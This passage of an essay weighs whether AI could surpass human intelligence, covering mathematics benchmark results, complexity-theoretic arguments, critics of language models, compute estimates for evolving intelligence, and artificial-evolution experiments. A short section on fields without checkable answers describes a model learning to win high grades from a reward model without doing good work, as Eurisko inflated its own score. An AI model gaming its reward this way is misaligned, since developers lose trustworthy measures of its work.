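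Ord expected progress to become more expensive, not to stop, so the steep rise in FrontierMath Tier 4 scores since his essay doesn't refute him. Expense matters to whether a method can be "easily" improved, in Chalmers's phrase. But even a poor rate of return might be enough if the distance from human-level AI to AI+ is short.

### Can a model surpass the people it learns from?

Training a model on human text does not necessarily limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote the text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Somebody who writes "3,599 = 59 × 61" may have started with 59 and 61 and multiplied them. A model that predicts the line from left to right has to find the factors from 3,599 alone.

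A model that learns by imitation can also average out its teachers' mistakes. If three players each independently choose the better of two chess moves 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote chooses it 64.8 per cent of the time. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500. But averaging can't correct mistakes that most of the teachers make. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them.

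In RL with checkable answers, the reward depends on whether an answer is right, not on whether any human could have found it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go only by playing against itself, and beat the best existing programs, which were already better than any human. Language models depend more on their initial ability. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, all of them will almost certainly fail, and the model will learn nothing from them. It has to work up to such problems through easier ones, and may never solve some of them.

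### The Erdős problems

Open mathematical problems are a good test of the claim about imitation, because there is no human solution to copy. In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Bloom chose the 68 from 652 open problems on his website. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a problem qualified only if a human's solution to it would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

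Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. All the other attempts reached the limit of $300 or 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could use a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

These precautions were necessary because it is easy to mistake a solution found in the literature for a new one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom explained that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about.

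Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. It succeeded in all six attempts at one of the original two problems and all four at the other, but in only 4 of 10 attempts at the three new ones. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. Compute for all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. More spending therefore helped, but most of the problems remained unsolved.

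By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. This shows that a quarter of a list of hard open problems can be solved quickly, but the number is not comparable with Astra's official score because the 17 solutions did not all come from the same company or keep to the same budget limit.

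The official score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to put it into Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results like the one on unit distance an existence proof that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. Such results refute the claim that a model can only repeat what is in its training text, but they don't show that Astra is a better mathematician than the people it learned from, who also prove new theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a solution may combine known techniques without a significant new idea, and that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to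 existing methods. But specialists had worked on most of these problems for decades without noticing any such change.

### Fields without checkable answers

Lean can check a mathematical proof automatically and at little cost, whereas most fields depend on human judgement. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round of First Proof, another test of AI in mathematics, thirty expert referees graded 39 solutions written in ordinary language, with two or three referees for each. That is manageable for an occasional test, but RL requires far more grading. A model that tries 1,000 problems 16 times each produces 16,000 solutions, and training then continues.

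Developers can train a second model to predict the judges' grades and use its predictions to reward the first. The first model may then learn to get high grades from the second without doing good work, much as one of Eurisko's heuristics inflated its own score. The quality of the judging limits what the model can learn. This limit may still be above the human level, because people can often recognise better work than they could produce, as when a reader prefers one novel to another but couldn't write either.

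In some fields, feedback comes slowly or not at all. A drug trial can take years, and a national economic policy may never get a fair test. If skills learned in mathematics and programming carry over to such fields, a model may improve in them without much direct feedback. If they don't, machine learning could produce systems that are far better than any human at mathematics but worse than a capable manager at running a company. Chalmers's argument requires systems that are more intelligent in a broad sense, so this possibility is a more serious difficulty for it than the supposed limit on what a system can learn by imitation.

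### The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, which means that no method can do it in polynomial time. The time and data required would soon become astronomical as situations become more complex. If the theorem holds, all these questions about data and cost are unnecessary.

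They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data are free of errors, she can use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program is sure to exist. Each data point consists of a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, and something a human might do in it. With a probability that is not negligible, she must find a program A that satisfies

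Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that humans might show in situation s. The fraction is the chance of choosing a human-like behaviour at random. The program only has to do slightly better than that, by a margin ε(n). This margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if one of two possible behaviours is human-like, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program needs to choose the human-like behaviour 50.01 per cent of the time.

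The proof depends on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given random strings, each with a 0 or a 1 attached. Either some short, fast program predicts the attached digit perfectly, or no short program does appreciably better than chance, and the solver must find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable under standard assumptions about complexity.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could give it the strings as situations and the digits as behaviours, let it learn a program, and test that program on new strings. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If repeated runs never produced a program that beat chance, a perfect program would almost certainly not exist. The learning method would thus solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so it cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system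 built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but behaves wrongly in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step that replaces human behaviour with the puzzle's strings. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on data from humans, but the proof requires it to work on any data that a fast procedure can generate, including data designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. The proof therefore shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

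The same reasoning would also rule out things that machines can already do. It doesn't depend on the data being about humans, so it would also imply that nobody can train a network to classify the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks have done this well since 2012. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues, who describe people as able to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems, might answer that human thought is general enough to make human behaviour almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy replies that this claim would need its own proof. People have limited working memory and can't carry out every procedure in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the data may include the intermediate steps, which makes the procedure easier to learn. Learning methods also have built-in biases that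 suit some kinds of pattern. For example, the biases of image networks suit photographs.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that physical processes on Earth have already produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings were intractable and P ≠ NP, our existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident. This is evidence against the idea that every method of producing them is intractable, but weaker evidence against the theorem, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour.

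Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the proof, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. His rebuttal appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem that year in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, saying that the sun will die before machine learning creates human-level AI, but didn't mention his criticism. Even a sound theorem about human-like behaviour would leave another way to build AI, since a system rewarded for right answers can become intelligent without behaving like a human.

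### What the critics think is missing

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* recommends learning and search, but he does not think LLMs are a good example of the lesson. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he said that they learn what people would say, while an intelligent agent learns what will happen and acts to achieve a goal. He also criticised their lack of continual learning. People learn from their work every day, but an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, though he gave no date. The growth of RL partly supports his view, although most RL takes place before a model is released.

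Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in December 2024 that training on ever more internet text would end because there is only one internet. In November 2025 he told the same podcast that today's models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice but becomes a worse programmer than a talented student who practised for 100. He expected current methods to keep improving but still fall short of human-like learning, which he thought was 5 to 20 years away. The Erdős results don't test whether models generalise as well as people, because Astra may, like the first student, owe its success to extensive practice. A better test would be how quickly a model learns a field that was absent from its training.

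Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that human-level intelligence requires a world model, an internal model that can predict the effects of actions in the world. Guerzhoy notes that a large enough network could in principle represent such a model, so the issue is whether it can learn one from text. In 2022 LeCun claimed that no model trained on text, however powerful, would ever learn that pushing a table also moves the object lying on it. Language models were answering questions about this correctly within about a year.

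LeCun has also argued that errors in long answers accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and 10,000 tokens, this probability is less than 1 in 20,000. But models can notice a mistake and go back, so errors need not be irretrievable. Astra produced two official proofs, each after about 15 hours of work, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument, at least where a checker reports mistakes.

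Gary Marcus doubts that LLMs can reliably follow a procedure in unfamiliar or complicated cases. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed at larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. With n discs it takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs need 255 and 12 need 4,095. Marcus's *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* accepts that the longest solutions would not fit into some models' answers, but denies that this explains the results as a whole. A model that can run code avoids the difficulty by writing a short program for the puzzle. Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, so he can regard this as support for his view, and he could say the same of Astra and Lean.

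In December 2024, Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check, and AI has come much closer to this since the bet. Another is to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and no program can check whether a book meets that standard.

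## How much computation would it take to evolve intelligence?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so artificial evolution has a precedent that direct programming lacks. Chalmers argues from this precedent that we can probably produce human-level intelligence too, and much faster, because unlike evolution we can plan ahead. The roboticist Hans Moravec made much the same argument in 1976, pointing out that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it.

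Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution's success suggests that producing intelligence is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably manage it by some method. This requires evidence that engineers are good at such problems, which can't be found in the history of life, and anyone already optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evidence from evolution. In the second, engineers run artificial evolution on computers fast enough to repeat in a few years what natural selection did over hundreds of millions. Whether they could do this depends on how much computation it would take. Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce.

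### The observer selection effect

In a universe with a billion planets that have life, intelligence might evolve on nearly all of them, or it might require so much luck that it evolves on only one. Either way, intelligent beings who study their own origins will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, because there is nobody to study anything on the planets where it failed. So the fact that we evolved doesn't obviously tell us how likely evolution is to produce intelligence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example of the hard case, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. Engineers in such a universe could re-run evolution on a simulated Earth an enormous number of times without producing it.

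How much we can learn from our existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two leading answers with a coin toss. God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, if the coin lands heads, and a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000, if it lands tails. You know this, and you discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, in this case the people in the rooms. After heads, everybody is in one of the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 per cent of people are. The probability of heads is therefore 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you look at your room number, tails is 100 times as probable as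 heads, because it would create 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, so the probability returns to one half.

The self-sampling assumption alone doesn't favour either of the two universes, since in both of them every intelligent being comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. The self-indication assumption favours the first universe by a factor of about a billion, because it contains about a billion times as many civilisations. Compared with the case where intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the factor is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence made this hard case a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, somebody who accepted the self-indication assumption should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve.

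That is a lot to conclude from one's own existence. By the same principle, anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do. People who can't accept this have to look at how life developed on Earth.

### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors developed everything human intelligence requires, but it does not guarantee the same for other branches of the tree of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later developed memory, visual communication and tool use. So did the corvids, the family of crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight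 wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If it took extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to abilities like these, we would not expect several separate lines on one planet to have developed them.

Shulman sets out three remaining possibilities in lecture slides. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from that early ancestor. There may be a very hard step between the level of crows, octopuses or chimpanzees and that of humans. Or the ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Similarly, eyes developed in many separate lines of animals, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. This last possibility could make artificial evolution harder, since engineers might start from a design without that advantage.

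The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is only weak evidence for a hard step just below that level, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans have already caused mass extinctions.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the Earth's age also suggests intelligence is rare. The planet is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we should expect to find ourselves early in the Earth's history. If it typically took far longer, the few civilisations that arose would still have done so while their planets were habitable, as ours did. It would be a coincidence if the typical time were close to the habitable period.

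But the timing also limits the number of unlikely steps. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that produce intelligence at all, the share that do so as early as the Earth did is therefore about

(4.5/5.6)ⁿ.

For seven hard steps this is about 22 per cent, close to the 21 per cent that Robin Hanson calculated. For a hundred steps it is less than one in a billion. So there may have been a few steps of almost any difficulty, but probably not dozens. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

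In his reply, Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption and agreed that the selection effect doesn't undercut the evidence from octopuses. He also thought that artificial evolution could reach intelligence by a quite different route, without repeating the whole history of life. But he concluded that the evolutionary argument should probably be secondary to the argument from brain emulation.

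This concession matters more than he suggests, because emulation is not an extendible method. He still needs evolution, learning or some other method to get from human-level AI to AI+.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems when they estimate how much computation it would take to re-run evolution. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to evolve the chemistry that supplies living cells with energy.

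The estimate starts with the number of neurons alive at any one time. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. That is probably too high, since most smaller insects may have only a few thousand each. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵.

The next figure is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second. A very simple model takes about 1,000. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Dividing the neuron into compartments multiplies that number by 1,000 to 10,000. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units may need 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than the very simple model.

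Finally, they allow a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. Multiplying the three figures gives the total computation:

| Type of model | Operations per neuron per second | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
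| Neuron in compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second to evolve intelligence in a year. The upper figure agrees with the table, but their inputs give 10³⁴ for the lower one. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and they thought that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

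Bostrom returned to the question in his book *Superintelligence*. In an online discussion of the book, *Superintelligence reading group 3*, Paul Christiano gave Bostrom's range as 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a year. Christiano estimated that $500 billion would buy about 10²⁰, which leaves a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She started from several biological quantities, or anchors. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. These appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. As the typical animal she takes the nematode, a tiny worm. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any time, and she assumes that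 each performs about 10,000 operations a second, so the total is

10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

By her figures, today's humans together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a second, nearly as many as the nematodes, but humans did not exist for most of evolutionary history.

The two estimates agree if simulating a neuron takes about one operation a second. If simulating a neuron requires a detailed model, Shulman and Bostrom's figure is up to ten orders of magnitude higher.

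Cotra herself doubts that evolution is the best starting point, because using it assumes that human designers have hardly improved on natural selection. She gave it a weight of 10 per cent among her six anchors, according to *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023). Ahuja and Schmidt treat it as a soft upper limit on the computation needed, assuming that people's methods are at least as efficient as evolution's.

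### How far away is 10⁴¹ FLOP?

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure is larger by a factor of

10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴,

or about 14 powers of ten. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach it in about 20 years.

Growth at this rate may not last, because much of it comes from spending more money. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, which is about 1.4 times a year. If computation gets cheaper at that rate, spending has to rise about 3.5-fold a year for the computation used to grow fivefold. Starting at $300 million, the cost of a training run would pass the world's annual output in about ten years. With a constant budget, increasing computation by the same 14 powers of ten would take about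 96 years.

### What could lower the figure

Engineers could probably evolve intelligence much more efficiently than nature did, because natural selection doesn't specifically favor intelligence. A better brain may use more energy and take longer to mature, so the less intelligent animal often leaves more offspring. Where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to become useful. Much selection acts on other traits, as when parasites and immune systems evolve in response to each other, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could avoid much of this waste by selecting directly for intelligence with gradually harder tests.

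These tests could also be much shorter than an animal's life. If an hour's test revealed as much about a candidate as a year in the wild, the computation would fall by a factor of 8,760, or almost four powers of ten. But an hour is too short to reveal some abilities. A test of learning, for example, has to last long enough for the candidate to learn something. Cotra thinks transformative AI may need abilities that natural selection tested over many years, such as learning efficiently from little experience.

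Shulman and Bostrom say that the total saving could be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that even a rough estimate is difficult. A saving of ten powers would reduce Cotra's figure to 10³¹ FLOP, about six years away at fivefold growth. A saving of 25 would reduce it to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a computer performing 10¹² operations a second could do in under three hours. Nobody has evolved human-level intelligence with so little computation, so if savings that large are possible, nobody has found out how to make them. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra made the more modest assumption that better algorithms could eventually reduce the requirement to 0.001 per cent of its 2020 level, which would be 10³⁶ FLOP.

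### What could raise it

Cotra's calculation covers brains but not the world around them. In his 2022 post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Nuño Sempere objected that a world rich enough to produce intelligence might take a lot of computation to simulate. A commenter worked out how detailed the world could be without adding much to the total. The commenter allowed 4 × 10²⁴ operations a second for the Earth's surface of 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Each ten-metre square then gets almost 10¹² operations a second, roughly as many as a high-end graphics card performs, which seemed enough for a detailed physical simulation. But if each of the 10²¹ worms needed 10¹¹ operations a second for its own surroundings, the total would rise to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

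Simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules would take about 10⁶⁰ FLOP, according to one estimate in Ahuja and Schmidt's survey. Evolving intelligence probably requires far less detail. Mathematics and games take little computation to simulate, and AlphaZero needed only a board game, but nobody knows whether general intelligence could develop in such a simple world. Engineers could avoid simulation by testing robots in the real world, but evolution could then run no faster than real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think repeating its important developments might take millions of years.

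Better algorithms may not do much to reduce the computation needed to simulate environments. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes an experiment in which an image-recognition network from 2019 needed about 44 times less training compute than one from 2012 to reach the same performance. However, a participant in the discussion of Sempere's post doubted that such trends apply to simulating environments.

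Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to set an upper limit on the figure by estimating how much energy the Earth has received from the Sun. They converted this energy into computation at the efficiency of the human body, which gave about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure. At the greatest efficiency that physics allows, the result would be 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

However, this kind of limit applies only to what happened on Earth, and Earth may have been lucky. If only one in a million planets like ours produced human-level intelligence, engineers would need about a million runs on average, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a correction for luck of up to a factor of a million. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard universe, evolving intelligence would take about 10¹⁰⁴¹ FLOP. Because we can't tell from our own planet how many others failed, the selection effect weakens both the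 20-year estimate and the general argument from evolution.

### Extending an evolved system

Suppose engineers did evolve human-level AI at the full price of 10⁴¹ FLOP. They would not have to start again from worms to go further, because they could keep the final population and let it evolve for more generations. Human evolution suggests that this might cost relatively little. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at fewer than 10 million. Suppose there had been that many of our ancestors throughout the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees (about 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds), each with a modern brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Cotra assumes. Their brains would have performed

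10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × 2 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP,

one fifty-thousandth of the original cost. On any intuitive scale, the distance from an ape to a human is larger than the distance from an average human to the most intelligent one. Engineers who could afford to reach the human level in this way could therefore easily afford to continue the process for as long again.

Continuing is less certain to work. The step from ape to human may have been the one hard step that the timing allows, in which case we see it only because it succeeded. An evolved population might also settle at a local maximum, where more generations bring no improvement. Engineers would then have to improve the evolutionary algorithm. They could try some changes on the existing population, such as a new test of intelligence or a different mutation rate. But changing how genes describe a brain might force them to start over, and they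 could not make many attempts at 10⁴¹ FLOP each.

Even so, the amount of computation required is a much stronger reason to doubt that artificial evolution will be the first method to reach human-level intelligence than to doubt that people could extend it afterwards.

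## Why do artificial evolution experiments stall?

More computing power helps artificial evolution only if the population keeps improving for as long as the program runs. Most experiments produce a burst of new forms and then stall long before their designers run out of computing time. Since about 1990, researchers have been trying to achieve open-ended evolution, which would keep producing new and more complex forms.

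### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argues that most simulations of evolution are dead ends because their designers decide in advance what counts as success. Ray, a biologist, therefore gave his own system, Tierra, no fitness score. Tierra is a simulated computer with room in memory for 60,000 instructions, filled by programs that copy themselves. Random copying errors introduce variation. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts removing programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors.

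Ray wrote only the first program in Tierra, which has 80 instructions. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much memory and copies itself there. A single wrong bit can make a marker in the middle look like the end marker. The program then calculates its length as 45, and its offspring lack the second half, which contains the copying routine. These offspring can't reproduce alone, but programs in Tierra can run each other's code, so they use a neighbour's copying routine. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

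Programs of 79 instructions then became resistant to the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could overcome the resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved next. They took control of any parasite that ran their code and made it copy them instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. Some of the hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only in groups, and cheats soon invaded the groups.

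Ray had designed none of this, and he called it open-ended evolution. Later evidence suggests that it wasn't open-ended. In 2003 Russell Standish measured the complexity of the programs in a Tierra run and found that they grew longer without becoming more complex. In the 1990s Ray spread Tierra over a network of computers, hoping for something like the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared, but no such explosion occurred. *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, a 1999 doctoral thesis, introduced a related system called Cosmos mainly to investigate what open-ended evolution requires.

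Tierra probably stalled because its programs only have to copy themselves. Once they can do this quickly and cope with neighbouring programs, a more complex program has no advantage over a simple one.

### Stepping stones in Avida

Avida, a later system of the same kind, also rewards programs for particular abilities. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to find out how evolution can produce an ability that no single mutation could supply. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but do nothing else. A program ran faster, and so reproduced faster, if it could perform any of nine logical functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and returns a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

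When all nine functions earned a reward, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 populations evolved it, although they tried more distinct programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

The simpler functions matter so much because an ability that needs a dozen or more instructions can hardly appear unless most of them are already there for some other reason. A rough calculation shows why. A copying error replaced any given instruction about once in 400 copies, with one of 25 others, so a particular mutation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each birth. If generations stayed as long as they were at the start, each run had about 57 million births. A particular mutation would then occur about 5,700 times per run, and a particular pair would occur in the same birth about once every two runs, but three particular mutations would practically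 never occur together. In the first program with EQU that the researchers analysed in detail, 35 instructions were essential to the function, and 22 of these also served simpler ones.

Fitness need not rise at every step, though. This program's ancestry included 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last mutation before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, EQU no longer worked.

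Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good answer for biology, but engineers who want to evolve intelligence would have to provide the steps themselves, and nobody knows which abilities lie between human-level AI and AI+. But the Avida results suggest that people need not find exactly the right steps. In 36 further settings, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

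### Why progress stops

Avida has a built-in limit because it rewards only nine functions, each once. Performing one of the easiest functions doubles a program's speed, performing EQU multiplies it by 32, and performing all nine multiplies it by 2²⁵, or about 34 million. After that, a program can improve only by copying itself more efficiently. Evolution in a fixed environment like this stalls once programs perform every function the designers chose to reward.

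A fitness score can also reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze and is scored on its straight-line distance from the exit. A robot that runs into a dead end beside the exit scores better than one that sets off down the right corridor, which at first leads away from the exit. Selection then fills the population with robots that are good at reaching the dead end.

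Ray was more worried about the encoding, the way a list of symbols specifies a program. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, partly because there are so many possible instructions. Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, has only about ten basic instructions, but Ray counted some 10¹¹ once he included the numbers and addresses that go with them. He gave Tierra's language 32 instructions in all. He also let programs find each other's code by matching patterns, much as proteins do, instead of by exact address. Tierra shows that such a language can support evolution, but evolution there still stalled, so a better encoding isn't enough.

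Populations may also be too small to produce rare but useful combinations, but making them larger can't easily make up for missing stepping stones. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU tried nearly twice as many programs as the others and still failed to evolve it. By the calculation above, a population 10,000 times as large would produce a particular triple of mutations about as often as the original produced a particular pair.

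The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev proposed a more fundamental obstacle in 2019. Biologists often picture evolution as climbing a landscape in which height is fitness. Kaznatcheev proved that on some landscapes the number of steps to even the nearest peak can grow exponentially with the number of genes, whereas biologists tend to assume that a population soon reaches a local peak. Under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP, no evolutionary process can find a peak quickly on all the landscapes of a common kind. These are mathematical results about possible landscapes, and nobody knows how many real ones are this hard. Evolution on a hard landscape also need not halt, because a population can keep improving for an extremely long time without reaching a peak, where improvement would stop.

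### Lenski's bacteria

Living bacteria behave rather like this. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida experiment, put *E. coli* into twelve flasks with a little sugar. Every day since then, researchers have moved a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, which allows between six and seven generations a day. They regularly freeze samples so that they can make bacteria compete with their ancestors.

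In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that average fitness had risen for 50,000 generations and that a curve without an upper limit fitted the data better than one that levels off. It has the form

w = (1 + bt)ᵃ,

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. With a at about 0.1 and b at about 0.005, fitness is roughly 1.5 after 10,000 generations and 1.7 after 50,000. It would take more than 200,000 generations, or over 80 years in the laboratory, to reach 2. Discover Magazine's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment* compares the optimum to a goalpost that keeps receding.

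The bacteria also surprised Lenski by doing something new. On the experiment's website, The LTEE, he explains that he had kept the environment as simple as possible, which should have limited the opportunity for new functions. But after about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in all the flasks from the start but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. When Zachary Blount restarted evolution from frozen samples, the ability appeared again only in those from after about generation 20,000. It had evidently built on earlier mutations, as complex functions built on simpler ones in Avida.

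A fixed environment therefore doesn't have to stop evolution. The bacteria have several advantages over the programs in Avida, including populations of about 500 million cells at the end of each day and genomes of more than 4 million letters. They had also been evolving for billions of years before the experiment began. This makes them a closer parallel to Chalmers's step from human-level AI to AI+, in which people would be extending a system that already works well. But in a flask, fitness means growing fast, and the bacteria have lost abilities they no longer use. The experiment shows that an evolved system can keep improving for a long time, but not that it will become more complex.

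### How to tell whether evolution is still producing novelty

Fitness and novelty can each increase without the other, so researchers need a separate measure of novelty. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed one in the 1990s. Each new component, such as a gene or a program, has a counter that goes up for as long as the component survives. Researchers also run a "shadow" copy of the experiment with the same numbers of births, deaths and mutations, but choose the survivors at random. A component that lasts much longer than any in the shadow run has probably lasted because it is useful. If new components keep passing this test, evolution is still producing useful novelty.

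By this measure, the fossil record shows continuing novelty, while the artificial systems that Bedau and his colleagues tested do not. Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that his own system, Geb, did show it. But the result depends on what counts as a component. If every slightly different program counts, a system can meet the measure by endlessly producing successful variants of the same basic design.

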